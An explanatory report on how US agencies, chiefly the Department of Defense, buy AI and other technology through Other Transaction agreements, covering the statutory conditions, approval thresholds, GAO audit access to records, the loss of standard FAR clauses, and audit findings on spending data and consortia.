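# Oversight of AI bought through Other Transaction agreements: which safety, audit, data and termination terms remain

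## What is an Other Transaction agreement, and why is AI bought with one?

An Other Transaction (OT) agreement is a legally binding agreement between a US federal agency and a company, university or other outside party. It is not a standard procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement (a grant-like award under which the agency joins in the work). The abbreviation OTA, common in government documents, can mean either the agreement or the legal authority behind it. The Department of Defense is by far the largest user of OT agreements, which it signs to pay for research, try out prototypes and buy successful prototypes in quantity. Since 2025 they have also been its default way of buying software, and in July 2025 it signed them with four leading AI companies.

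Most federal purchasing rules do not apply to OT agreements. An ordinary contract has standard clauses that let the government examine costs, claim rights in data and end the deal early. Under an OT agreement, most such rights exist only if the negotiators write them in. An agency's ability to test an AI model, see its supplier's records or stop using the system therefore depends heavily on the terms its officials negotiated.

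### The ordinary contract

The Department of Defense commits more than $300 billion a year to goods, services and research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*, most of that spending falls under procurement statutes, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which is the main rulebook for federal contracts, and a defense supplement to the FAR. A purchase under the FAR is called a FAR contract.

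The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes the usual course of such a contract in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The buying agency defines what it needs, prepares a solicitation (the formal request for offers), evaluates the offers, negotiates prices and chooses a supplier. It then monitors the work and administers the contract until closeout. The contract can carry a fixed price if the requirements are clear enough to price in advance; otherwise, the agency may reimburse the supplier's costs. Shorter procedures exist for products already on sale to the public, which can include AI. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, used a fixed-price order under the FAR to license facial matching software that helps check travelers' identities at airports.

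Much of the government's protection in a FAR contract comes from standard clauses, which the contracting officer does not have to write. Contracting officials described several of them to GAO for its earlier review, *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). The government can terminate a FAR contract on its own, while the supplier generally cannot. Larger contracts for noncommercial work require the supplier to follow cost accounting standards, which are common rules for calculating and allocating costs that help the government spot overcharging. Other clauses may require a supplier to provide data supporting its prices. The FAR also sets the framework for intellectual property, under which the government's rights depend partly on who paid for the development.

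### Defined by what it is not

An OT agreement has no such form. In its *Other Transactions Guide* (2023), the Department of Defense explains that the law defines these agreements by what they are not, so a rule written solely for procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements does not apply to them. Laws with no special connection to purchasing, such as export controls and criminal law, still apply, and Congress has attached some conditions to the authority to use OT agreements. The department also explains that an OT agreement is a contract in the ordinary legal sense, which is often misunderstood. It has an offer, an acceptance and something of value on each side, and either party can enforce it.

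GAO describes the two sides as starting from a "blank sheet of paper". Carpenter and Neenan (2024) write in *Defense Primer*, a briefing for Congress, that the exemptions that give the department flexibility also remove rules meant to promote transparency, accountability and competition.

The terms are worked out by an agreements officer, who has authority to negotiate and sign for the government but need not be a contracting officer. The Department of Defense advises agreements officers against merely copying earlier agreements and expects them to exercise judgment in a relatively unstructured setting, with help from lawyers, engineers and pricing staff. Experienced agreements officers are in short supply, and officials in one part of the department told GAO that they had turned down some requests for production agreements because they lacked them.

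### Where the authority came from

The idea dates from 1958, when the act that created NASA gave the agency power to enter into "other transactions". In 1989 Congress extended the power to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) for advanced research, and in 1993 it temporarily let DARPA use it for prototypes. The military services gained the prototype authority in 1996. A first path to production followed in 2001, limited to a set number of units at a target price. In 2015 Congress made the prototype authority permanent and widened the path to production.

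DARPA's first prototype agreement, in 1994, was for the drone that became Global Hawk. Instead of detailed specifications, the agency issued a two-page description of an aircraft that had to reach 60,000 feet, stay up for 24 hours and cost no more than $10 million. The contractor could trade one feature against another as long as it kept to the price.

Congress has kept adding uses for OT agreements. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 lets defense agencies use them for military construction and repair, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (Kwastel and Murphy, 2026), from the research organization MITRE, proposes a larger step, letting the department buy finished commercial products this way without any research or prototype. Lawmakers did not adopt that proposal, so outside construction, a defense OT agreement must still begin with research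 or a prototype.

Several civilian agencies have broader powers and can use OT agreements beyond research and prototyping. Kwastel and Murphy list NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Commerce, the Office of the National Cyber Director and a nuclear detection office in the Department of Homeland Security. These agencies spend little through OT agreements. Civilian agencies accounted for about $395 million in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it from the National Institutes of Health, according to GovSpend's *Other Transactions (OTs)*, a vendor's analysis of federal data.

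### Research, prototype, production

Defense OT agreements come in three types. A research agreement pays for basic, applied or advanced research, usually on technology with both civilian and military uses. A prototype agreement pays to build something or try it out. A production agreement buys the result on a larger scale, and it has to follow a successful prototype.

A "prototype" can be the first model of a new machine, but it can also be a proof of concept, a round of software development or, in the words of the statute, a "novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". Under this last category, an AI chatbot already on sale to the public can be the subject of a prototype agreement if a military command wants to test whether it works on military tasks, even though the company may have little to invent.

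### One purchase, step by step

A purchase typically starts with a problem, such as Air Force operations centers' staff once having to plan aerial refueling by hand on a whiteboard. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Department of Defense's office for bringing in commercial technology, wrote a problem statement with the Air Force program office and left the solution to industry. It used a commercial solutions opening, a competitive call with three rounds. Companies first send a paper of about five pages or a deck of fifteen slides, which officials judge on relevance, technical merit, business viability and innovation. Those that pass make a pitch with a rough cost and schedule, and discuss data rights. The last round is a full proposal. Agencies can also design their own method, and the department's suggestions include hackathons, prize contests and oral presentations.

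The parties then negotiate the price, who owns equipment, what licence the government receives, how payments follow milestones, who may terminate and what happens in a dispute. The solicitation may invite companies to propose their own terms, and officials can share draft language and revise it with the supplier. The FAR generally restricts such exchanges while bidding is open. In the refueling case, an Army contracting office signed the prototype agreement 129 days after proposals came in.

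Changes are common while the supplier works, since neither side may know at the outset what the prototype will be able to do. An official must eventually decide in writing whether the project succeeded. The Department of Defense defines success as meeting the project's key technical goals, satisfying measures written into the agreement, or producing a particularly favorable or unexpected result that justifies production. This definition is loose, and the last criterion does not depend on any target set beforehand. An official may also declare one part of a project successful while the rest is unfinished.

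A successful prototype can lead to follow-on production without a new competition if the original award was competitive. The follow-on may be another OT agreement or a FAR contract, and several defense organizations may each make their own award based on the same prototype. The Air Force declared its project a success after the team deployed four applications, and in May 2018 it signed a production agreement to spread the method and software licences to other teams. The department estimated that the refueling tool alone saved about $200,000 a day in fuel.

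Production can cost far more than the prototype. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then scaled it back after technical problems. GAO found that the Army had committed about $1.4 billion by April 2025.

### Consortia

The government often deals with a consortium instead of a single company. A consortium is a group of firms, universities and nonprofits organized around a field such as space or information warfare, and an agency can offer its projects to the members. The government pays a management organization, typically a nonprofit, to recruit members and circulate requests for proposals. The four consortia that GAO examined had between 629 and 1,262 members.

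Consortia handled half of the department's prototype money from fiscal 2021 through 2024. Federal data list one consortium manager, Advanced Technology International, as the recipient of $15.5 billion over those years, most of which it passed on to projects and members.

### The scale of spending

Defense spending through prototype and production agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, by GAO's count. It has since leveled off. GovSpend puts the defense total for fiscal 2025 at $17.9 billion and the total for all agencies at $18.3 billion, or 2.3 percent of federal awards. Partway through fiscal 2026, it had counted $8.9 billion in defense awards.

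AI accounts for a modest share of defense OT spending. *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026), by the market-research service GovWin IQ, reports that spending on AI and machine learning through these agreements peaked at $1.3 billion in fiscal 2023 and has declined since. Over the same years, the number of agreements for information technology, which here includes drones and satellite communications, rose from 2,125 to 2,797. GovWin IQ says this is because the department is buying more commercial technology, which tends to cost less than custom engineering.

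### The 2025 preference for OT agreements

On 6 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made OT agreements and commercial solutions openings the default for buying software in programs that are on the Department of Defense's software acquisition pathway, are still in planning and meet the statutory conditions. The department's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025), which contains the order, also forbids its components to issue guidance more restrictive than statute requires. This leaves a military service little room to set general limits on when its staff should use an OT agreement.

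A month later President Trump extended the preference to all defense buying. His *Executive Order 14265* (2025) asked for a reform plan that included "a general preference for Other Transactions Authority", told the secretary to prioritize such methods in pending purchases while the plan was being prepared, and called for incentives for officials who use them. According to *The Rise of OTA in Defense Contracting*, by the law firm PilieroMazza, Hegseth signaled in November 2025 that a mandate to use OT agreements and similar routes whenever feasible would follow.

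Practice changed less than policy at first. GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) compared the quarter in which Hegseth signed the March memo with the next one and called the directive apparently "stillborn". That is a little harsh, because new awards and modifications rose by 220 between the two quarters, compared with 100 over the same period a year earlier. But spending barely changed, going from roughly $3.8 billion to $4.0 billion, because a fall at the Army offset most of the growth at the Air Force and Navy. Two quarters is also a short time to judge an order that covers only programs still in planning.

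### The July 2025 AI awards and the reasons for the route

In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded OT agreements to four AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to GAO, the stated aim was to speed the adoption of advanced AI across the department. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, so the department could spend up to $800 million in total but was not committed to spending that much. A public dispute later arose over the uses permitted under the Anthropic agreement.

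The department had other flexible routes. A commercial solutions opening can lead to either a FAR contract or an OT agreement. The Air Force supported its own chatbot through a partnership intermediary agreement, under which an outside institute helps transfer technology to the government.

Agencies and suppliers give three main reasons for preferring OT agreements: intellectual property, accounting and speed. A company that has built a model with its own money may worry about the rights the government could gain by paying to adapt it, and an OT agreement lets the two sides settle those rights case by case. Companies may also worry about having to set up a special accounting system for government work. This concern applies mainly to custom work, because commercial contracts are exempt from the cost accounting standards, and full coverage begins only when a firm receives $50 million or more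 in covered awards. An AI company selling its ordinary product under a FAR contract would often avoid the burden anyway.

Officials most readily cite speed as the reason for using OT agreements. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a FAR contract can take two years to award, and that by then the agency is no longer buying innovation. In GAO's study of 18 weapons programs, officials reported that OT agreements took between one and 16 months to award and generally saved time. These are the recollections of people who chose OT agreements, and there is no matched set of FAR contracts to compare them with.

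The Department of Defense lists the belief that OT agreements are always faster as a common myth. An office may save no time if it runs its selection as though the FAR applied, or sends the agreement through the same chain of approvals as a FAR contract. Drafting the agreement can also take a long time because every term is open to negotiation.

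## Which legal requirements still apply?

A few terms are not negotiable because Congress has fixed them in law. These terms determine when the Department of Defense may use a prototype OT agreement, who must approve an expensive one, and when a prototype can lead straight to production. The rules are in two sections of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. Section 4021 authorizes OT agreements for research, and Section 4022 extends that power to prototypes.

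Both sections mainly regulate how officials reach an agreement rather than what it contains. The only clause section 4022 requires in an agreement gives GAO access to records. Neither section requires a safety test, gives the government a licence to use data or lets it end the work early.

### Four ways to qualify

An official may sign a prototype OT agreement only if at least one of these conditions holds:

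- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part "to a significant extent".
- Every significant participant outside the government is a small business or a nontraditional defense contractor.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least one third of the project's cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive, its top purchasing official, finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement. The reason must be either that it allows business arrangements that would not be feasible or appropriate under a contract, or that it could bring in suppliers a contract could not.

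A nontraditional defense contractor is a firm of any size that has done no defense work subject to the full cost accounting standards for at least a year. Commercial products are exempt from those standards, so even one of the world's richest technology companies can qualify if it sells the department only commercial products. This condition therefore excludes few AI developers. An established weapons maker can also meet it by giving an AI company a significant part of the project, and section 4022 does not define "significant".

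Sharing the cost would be harder, because a company generally cannot count money it spent before the agreement took effect, such as the cost of training an existing model, toward its share. It can count spending during the negotiations if an official finds in writing that the spending was appropriate and was made in anticipation of the agreement.

### Competition

Section 4022 requires officials to use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable". Under a FAR contract, an official who wants to skip full competition must fit the purchase into a listed exception and usually justify the choice in writing. Section 4022 has no such list and requires no written justification. Officials have a stronger incentive to compete than this rule, because a prototype award made without competition does not qualify for a noncompetitive follow-on production award.

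The federal procurement ethics law still applies. It bars officials from leaking one bidder's proposal to another and restricts job talks between purchasing officials and bidders.

The public may have little information for judging how a competition went. Under section 4021 of the U.S. Code, nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act to compel release of a company's proposal for five years after the department receives it. The same protection covers business plans and technical information submitted in confidence.

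### Approvals above $100 million and $500 million

Who has to approve a prototype agreement depends on its expected cost to the department. At $100 million or less, section 4022 requires no senior approval. Above $100 million and up to $500 million, the head of the contracting activity, who runs the buying organization, must find in writing that the project will meet one of the entry conditions and that using an OT agreement is "essential to promoting the success of the prototype project".

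Above $500 million, the senior procurement executive makes the decision and must find that the agreement is essential to "critical national security objectives". The department must also notify the congressional defense committees in writing at least 30 days beforehand. The directors of DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Missile Defense Agency make both kinds of finding for their own agencies. None of these officials may delegate the decision.

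Congress has relaxed these checks over time. In 2017 it doubled the thresholds, which had been $50 million and $250 million. It also told the department to establish a preference for OT agreements in science, technology and prototyping programs, more than seven years before the March 2025 order on software. In 2021 it dropped a provision that tied research OT agreements to cases where a standard contract, grant or cooperative agreement was not feasible or appropriate. In December 2024 it moved both approvals down a level, from the senior procurement executive for the middle band and from an under secretary of defense for the largest prototypes.

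### From prototype to production

The shortcut to production requires a competitive prototype award and a successful project. The department can use it even if the original request for proposals did not mention production. In a consortium, one member's successful project is enough, so the department does not have to wait for the others to finish.

Production above $100 million requires a written finding by a senior official, such as a military service's acquisition executive or one of two under secretaries. The official must find that the original prototype met an entry condition, the production award meets the rules for follow-on work, and using the authority is essential to critical national security objectives. The ban on delegation does not name the acquisition executives or the under secretaries.

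The department must notify the congressional committees of a $600 million prototype a month in advance. For a production agreement worth several billion dollars, it need only notify them when it uses the authority, which leaves them little chance to object before the award.

Choosing a FAR contract for production would bring back the standard clauses, but section 4022 leaves that choice to the department.

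### The fiscal 2026 act and the 2027 bill

Congress revises defense purchasing law almost every year through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy. The fiscal 2026 act, signed on 18 December 2025, barely changed the prototype rules. Its only change to the wording of section 4022 was a spelling correction in an official's title, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. A separate provision allows one military housing project of up to $500 million.

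The Senate had wanted a larger change that would have let more firms qualify as nontraditional defense contractors, based on their research and bidding costs. The final NDAA left that out, according to Washington Technology's *Expanded 'non-traditional' contractor definition dropped from final NDAA* (2025).

Other parts of the act gave the department more ways to buy without relying on section 4022. GovWin's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* lists one change that allows follow-on production contracts after commercial solutions openings, and another that extends the department's power to buy items for experiments to prototyping.

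The fiscal 2027 act was not yet law in early December 2026. Williams (2026) reported in July, in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, that the House had passed its bill by 216 votes to 212. The Senate then voted 50 to 46 to take up its own version, short of the 60 votes needed, according to the legislative tracker Legis1. By 4 December, congressional leaders were adding export-control measures to a final package they expected to release within days (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

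The House committee chairman's draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, proposed modest changes to OT agreements. It would let officials give most weight to demonstrated performance, speed of delivery and fit with the department's needs when structuring payment for a prototype. They could still negotiate voluntary cost sharing. It would also set rules for the interest that consortium managers earn on advance payments. The draft's summary of these changes mentions no new approval, testing or safety requirement.

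### What falls away

Among the laws and rules that do not reach an OT agreement, six matter most for oversight:

- The FAR and its defense supplement supply standard clauses on inspection, changes, payment, data and termination.
- The Competition in Contracting Act requires full and open competition, with listed exceptions, and gives losing bidders a route to protest at GAO.
- The Contract Disputes Act gives each side a formal claims process, with appeal to a board or the Court of Federal Claims.
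- The cost accounting standards make contractors measure and allocate their costs consistently.
- The law on certified cost or pricing data makes a supplier certify that the cost information behind its price is accurate, current and complete.
- The Bayh-Dole Act lets contractors own inventions they make with federal research money, while the government keeps a licence and can, in limited cases, force the owner to license others.

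Negotiators can restore some of the missing requirements by copying a FAR clause, requiring a supplier to follow the cost standards or adopting Bayh-Dole's patent terms. A disputes clause can set up arbitration or a senior-level review, but the parties cannot give a court powers that Congress has withheld. A losing bidder's rights are even harder to restore by agreement, since the losing bidder does not take part in the negotiation.

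Losing the cost rules changes little for commercial AI, and the fiscal 2026 act narrowed the difference further. It exempted nontraditional defense contractors from the FAR's cost principles, certified cost data and the department's rules on business systems, according to PubKGroup's *A Sweeping NDAA Change Could Strip Away Decades of Cost Rules*, a repost of a Federal News Network report. For contracts with other suppliers, the act raised the thresholds to $10 million for certified cost data and $35 million for the cost accounting standards, effective after 30 June 2026, according to iQuasar's *FY2026 NDAA Signed into Law*, a summary for contractors.

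The bigger differences for AI purchases are in termination, disputes, competition and protests.

### What binds the government under any agreement

The Constitution still applies when an agency buys AI through an Other Transaction agreement, so the agreement cannot authorize an unreasonable search. Statutes such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also limit when agencies may collect communications. But surveillance law deals mainly with collection, and it leaves agencies considerable room to run AI on data they already hold lawfully or have bought.

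Appropriations law limits how much officials can spend and for what purpose. Under the Antideficiency Act, they may not commit more money than Congress has provided. Section 4021 lifts the general ban on paying suppliers in advance, but an agency that pays in advance gives up some of the leverage of withholding payment for poor work.

Criminal laws on bribery, false statements and theft of trade secrets apply to both officials and suppliers. These laws can punish or prevent misconduct, but they do not give an agency contractual rights such as access to a model's safety test results.

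Department policy also binds officials, though less firmly. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, centered on a requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Certain weapons need a senior review before development and another before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive those reviews for urgent military need.

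The department wrote this directive and can rewrite or cancel it. Under the fiscal 2024 defense act, it must tell the defense committees within 30 days of any change, but it does not need their consent. A clause that commits the government to department policy "as amended" therefore gives a supplier little protection if the policy changes. To hold the government to today's wording, the parties would have to write that wording into the agreement.

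### Required and negotiated levers compared

A statute or regulation imposes the required oversight terms whatever the parties prefer, but negotiated terms apply only if the parties write them into the agreement.

In *G. L. Christian and Associates v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims read a termination clause into an Army contract that lacked one, because regulations made the clause mandatory. OT agreements have no comparable regulations, so a government team that forgets to ask for a termination right may not have one.

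| Lever | FAR contract | Prototype OT agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for using the instrument | None comparable | Required: one of four |
| Competition | Required: full and open, with listed exceptions | Required "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| Senior approval | Required for many large awards made without full competition | Required above $100 million; notice to Congress above $500 million |
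| Procurement ethics rules | Required | Required |
| GAO access to records | Required on most large negotiated contracts | Required above $5 million, with exceptions |
| Agency audit of costs | Required mainly where payment depends on costs | Negotiated |
| Cost accounting standards | Required on large noncommercial contracts, with exemptions | Negotiated |
| Certified cost or pricing data | Required on some large noncommercial contracts | Negotiated |
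| Inspection of what the supplier delivers | Required | Negotiated |
| Rights in data and software | Required for custom work; commercial software usually comes under the seller's licence | Negotiated |
| Rights in inventions | Required for research work | Negotiated |
| Termination for convenience | Required | Negotiated |
| Disputes process | Required | Negotiated |
| Protest by a losing bidder | Required | Neither: the law allows some challenges, and the parties cannot add others |

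Most of the required oversight measures in the OT column apply before the agreement is signed. Once work is under way, the government relies mainly on the terms it negotiated, along with GAO's access to records.

### A $200 million AI prototype

Suppose an Army contracting office wants to pay an AI company $200 million over two years to adapt a language model for planning supply deliveries. The company sells only commercial products and will do most of the work, so it meets the entry condition for nontraditional contractors. The office runs a commercial solutions opening, which satisfies the competition requirement and leaves open the option of a later production award.

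At this price, the head of the contracting activity must sign the written finding. That person runs the organization that will make the award, so the check is not very independent. The finding must explain why an OT agreement is essential to the project's success, but it does not have to show that the office tried a FAR contract first. The agreement also needs the GAO clause. The Army does not have to notify Congress, and the two-year term does not change any of these requirements.

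At $90 million, the statute no longer requires a finding by the head of the contracting activity. An agreements officer with enough signing authority could approve the deal, although the Army's own rules might require more. The entry conditions, the competition rule and the GAO clause stay the same. The senior procurement executive would have to get involved only if the project relied on exceptional circumstances to qualify.

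For a $600 million agreement, the Army's senior procurement executive must find that it is essential to critical national security objectives. The defense committees must then get 30 days' notice before the Army can go ahead.

The calculation includes all options. A $90 million agreement with a $20 million option for a third year counts as $110 million and needs the written finding. But only the department's costs count, so a $600 million project for which the company pays $150 million counts as $450 million. That puts it in the middle band, which requires no notice to Congress.

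Section 4022 also has no rule for adding related agreements together. The four AI awards of July 2025 had ceilings of $200 million each. If each ceiling is treated as the expected cost, every award fell into the middle band and none required notice to Congress under this section, although a single $800 million agreement would have.

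## What can auditors see, and what have they found?

The records clause in section 4022 lets the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, examine records, but it gives the paying agency no such right. An agreements officer who wants to see a supplier's accounts, test reports or logs must negotiate for that access separately.

### The Comptroller General's clause

The U.S. Code requires any prototype agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments to include a clause letting the Comptroller General examine the records of every party and of any other entity that takes part in the work. In a consortium, this covers the member firm that builds the prototype as well as the management organization. GAO decides whether to use this right. A separate law lets the Comptroller General subpoena a private party's records when a statute or an agreement already gives access to them. Without the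 clause, GAO mostly has to rely on the agency's files and whatever the company volunteers.

The audit requirement does not apply to a company that, in the year before the agreement, signed no other agreement giving a government body audit access, so the newcomers that OT agreements are supposed to attract can be exempt. No official has to approve the exception or tell Congress about it. A newcomer whose first agreement has no audit clause also needs none in its next agreement, as long as it signs nothing else that has one. The statute applies the same test to a "subordinate element" of a company, so a new public-sector division might qualify even if its parent has contracts that allow audits.

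If a company's only government dealings in the previous year were OT agreements or cooperative agreements, GAO may examine only the types of records that the government could examine under those earlier agreements. For example, if they gave the government access only to invoices and time sheets, GAO can't examine other types of records.

The head of the contracting activity can waive the clause after finding that applying it would not be in the public interest. For the waiver to take effect, that official must notify Congress and the Comptroller General, with reasons, before signing the agreement. A waiver is therefore much more visible than the exception for newcomers.

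GAO's right to examine records ends three years after the government's final payment, but an AI system can stay in use longer than that. It is unclear whether a follow-on agreement would renew the right, because the statute requires the clause granting it in agreements to carry out a prototype project, and a production agreement may not count as one.

In the example of the Army's $200 million supply-planning model, suppose the AI company had won a large negotiated FAR contract six months earlier. That contract would normally have allowed audits, so the Army would have to include the full clause. If the company's only earlier deal was a small Navy OT agreement that opened its milestone reports to the government, GAO could examine milestone reports. If the company had never sold to the government, the Army could leave the clause out, even for a $200 million agreement.

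### Do "records" include test results, logs and training data?

Section 4022 does not define "records". The wording favors a broad reading because it does not limit GAO to financial records or to records about the agreement, and the subsection's heading refers to access to "information". The long-standing audit clause in FAR contracts gives the Comptroller General only "directly pertinent" records of transactions related to the contract, but it defines records to include computer data of any type. A company could reply that the rest of the subsection refers to "audit access", which suggests accounts and invoices, and that Congress is unlikely to have given GAO access to every file a company holds because the company sold the government one prototype.

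GAO could most easily claim reports of safety tests run for the project. If a company tested its model on the Army's planning task and wrote up the results, that report is a record of how it performed the agreement. Results from general testing before the model's public release would be harder to claim, because the company produced them for its own purposes, perhaps before the Army was a customer. The clause also covers only existing records, so GAO cannot use it to order a test for a hazard the company never tested for, or to put its own questions to the model.

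Auditors' access to usage logs depends largely on where the model runs. If it runs on a government network, the agency should hold the logs, and GAO can ask the agency for them under its general power to see federal records. If the company hosts the model, the logs are company records and the clause matters a great deal. But section 4022 does not require a company to keep logs, and one that deletes them after a month would have little to show an auditor in the third year.

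Auditors have the weakest claim to training data. The company probably trained its base model before the agreement, for all its customers, and it would call the data a trade secret and an input to its product, not a record of its work for the Army. Data the Army supplied to adapt the model is less of a problem because the Army should have its own copy.

Under the limit on record types, if a company's earlier OT agreement gave auditors access only to cost records, its test results and logs would stay off limits however broadly a court interpreted "records." An agreements officer can avoid most of this uncertainty by naming the records in the agreement, stating how long the company must keep them and giving the agency the same access as GAO.

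The Department of Defense also has an Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), which can subpoena documents from companies under federal law. Its published audits of OT agreements have dealt mainly with the government's files.

### What officials lose without cost audits

Under a FAR contract for custom work, the department's auditors can often check how a supplier accounts for its costs and the basis for its price. One official told GAO for its 2025 study of OT agreements that it is easier to bring in the department's audit services under a FAR contract. Another, who had signed a production OT agreement, thought the government would have negotiated a better deal under the FAR because the supplier would have had to disclose more about its proposed costs. Officials also said that some OT agreements let the supplier withdraw.

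These are opinions, and GAO had no FAR version of the same deal for comparison. But Army leaders seem to share the concern. Army officials who had planned to use OT agreements for production said their leadership told them the programs were too expensive for that and needed FAR contracts.

Cost rules also burden suppliers. Two Army programs had difficulty moving nontraditional firms from OT agreements to FAR contracts because the firms lacked, among other things, a government-approved accounting system. In one program, the main contractor bought the smaller firm and monitored its costs. In the other, the main contractor helped the firms comply, which took an extra two to three months.

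Little of this applies to an AI company selling a commercial model, since the FAR's cost rules mostly exempt such products. The FAR is also shrinking, because an April 2025 executive order told agencies to cut it back to provisions that statute requires or that are otherwise necessary. A cost audit of an AI supplier would show what it spent on computing and staff, but not how often the model gives a commander a wrong answer.

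### Eighteen weapon programs

For its 2025 study, GAO analyzed federal spending records for fiscal 2021 through 2024 and compared them with the department's reports to Congress. It also followed 18 weapon programs that had used prototype OT agreements: eight in Army air and missile defense, four in Army long-range fires (missiles and artillery) and six in space systems. GAO staff read acquisition strategies, briefings and agreements, and interviewed officials from every program. In describing its methods, GAO does not mention examining company records under the Comptroller General's clause.

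Ten of the 18 programs had moved, or planned to move, to FAR contracts for further development and production. Two planned to move to follow-on production without competition. Two satellite programs intended to deliver working systems through successive prototype agreements, with no production phase. The remaining four had not settled on a path, and the Army had canceled one of them, a long-range cannon, after the upgraded gun could not withstand repeated firing. GAO attributed that failure mainly to immature technology, not to the choice of an OT agreement.

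Officials cited protection against risk, better insight into costs, and a shortage of experienced agreements officers as reasons for using FAR contracts. But some of the ten programs had no real choice, because they still had years of development and testing ahead and could not yet show a successful prototype. That was the reason given for an Army missile program. GAO also selected the programs from its yearly reviews of the costliest weapons, so ten in 18 does not represent the share for OT agreements in general.

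It is even less informative about AI. Officials told GAO that complex, expensive weapons suit FAR contracts, while existing commercial products are better candidates for production OT agreements. The department has used its largest production OT agreements for software, information technology and adapted commercial goods. An AI system is therefore less likely than a missile to move from an OT agreement to a FAR contract, and may never be covered by the standard clauses.

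For example, the department awarded a prototype OT agreement in 2018 for the National Background Investigation Services system, software that supports security checks on federal workers. It planned to have the system fully working in 2019. Despite several delays to the prototype, it awarded a production OT agreement in 2021 and had committed $324 million to it by April 2025. GAO had separately found that the program lacked a reliable schedule and cost estimate. A FAR contract might have had the same delays.

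### What the spending data leave out

From fiscal 2021 through 2024, the Department of Defense committed $62.9 billion through prototype and production OT agreements, 90 percent of it for prototypes. Ten recipients accounted for 57 percent of the total. Tracing the money beyond the first recipient has been difficult for years, mostly because of consortia.

DoD OIG's *Audit of Other Transactions Awarded Through Consortiums* (2021) compared the Federal Procurement Data System, the government's database of awards, with the agreement files for 13 consortium agreements. The database listed the agreements at $24.6 billion, while the files showed 718 projects worth $8.7 billion. Contracting staff had typically entered the ceiling, the most the department might ever spend, and the database could not show individual projects. The gap was especially wide in the Department of the Navy, where three entries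 totaling $1.1 billion covered 72 projects worth $95 million.

Some entries were made up or wrong. For one agreement with no ceiling, staff entered $999,999,999, although its projects came to $41.6 million. A $2 billion agreement appeared twice. To keep track, offices maintained their own spreadsheets, some on individual hard drives, and these also had errors. One listed a $37 million project at $37,695, and another included a $50 million project that did not exist.

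The same confusion delayed the yearly report to Congress, because staff had to collect much of the data by hand. Officials finished the fiscal 2018 report in November 2019, though it was due at the end of December 2018. They finished the next one in April 2020, about four months late.

The database has improved since then. In 2021 GAO recommended tracking the consortium members that do the work, and in June 2022 the government added fields for their names. GAO later checked 2,431 consortium records from fiscal 2023 and 2024 and found that 2,036 correctly listed the firm doing the work. The other 395 listed the consortium manager instead. They covered about $911 million, or 6 percent of consortium money over the two years, a much smaller error than in 2021.

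Part of the cause is that some offices add each new project as a modification to the consortium's original agreement. The database then copies the original entry into the new record, and the officer cannot replace the consortium manager's name with the firm's. Agreements officers keep the correct names in their own files and could report them by hand, as at least one office had done.

There is a worse gap when a prototype goes into production. The department can count its production OT agreements, which came to $2 billion in fiscal 2024, but it has no reliable way to count FAR production contracts that grew out of prototype agreements. DoD OIG had already warned in *Tracking of Follow-On Production Other Transaction Agreements* (2022) of a lack of policies and procedures for tracking follow-on production agreements.

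For fiscal 2023, the department reported 48 such FAR contracts to Congress. GAO found that only seven were FAR production contracts and that most of the rest were OT agreements. Officials said they had left out a field when they asked offices for the data, and they restored it the following year. They had also discussed changing the database but did not pursue it because it was not a priority.

As a result, nobody can state what share of prototype agreements across the Defense Department leads to equipment in use, so its leaders cannot judge whether the growth in OT spending has been worthwhile. The Defense Innovation Unit does keep such figures for its own work. It awarded 450 prototype agreements from fiscal 2016 through 2023 and moved 62 projects, about 14 percent, into production.

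The data are also weak on who benefits. About 94 percent of OT money in fiscal 2021 through 2024 went to agreements that reported significant participation by a nontraditional defense contractor. The database records this participation only as a yes or no, so it does not show whether the nontraditional firm led the project or supplied one component, or how much of the $59 billion reached such firms. Microsoft counts as nontraditional and received $1.7 billion. In the fiscal 2025 defense act, Congress told the department to set up a process by December 2025 to track the number and value of awards to nontraditional firms and small businesses.

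### When the file is empty

Auditors can check whether officials followed the competition and entry rules only if the officials recorded how they applied them. In its 2021 audit, DoD OIG described a Marine Corps office that had compared the capabilities of 11 consortia and then gone straight to the manager of the two that best fitted its needs. The office issued no request for proposals and had no pricing information. Its file contained a market research spreadsheet and the agreement, but nothing showing that the deal qualified for an OT agreement or that a lawyer had reviewed the choice. The Navy argued that the market research was a reasonable basis for skipping a formal competition. The auditors disagreed because the research had identified enough qualified candidates to hold one.

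In March 2021, the Army made a much larger award to a single supplier, giving the accounting and consulting firm KPMG an OT agreement to speed up antibody treatment for COVID-19 patients on behalf of the Department of Health and Human Services. According to the *DoD Office of Inspector General Review of Other Transaction Agreement W912CG-21-9-0001* (2023), the Army asked three firms for short proposals and gave them one day to reply, and two did. KPMG began work under a $150 million cap before it had submitted a full cost proposal. The parties later agreed on $142.7 million, and the government had spent $44.7 million when it ended the agreement.

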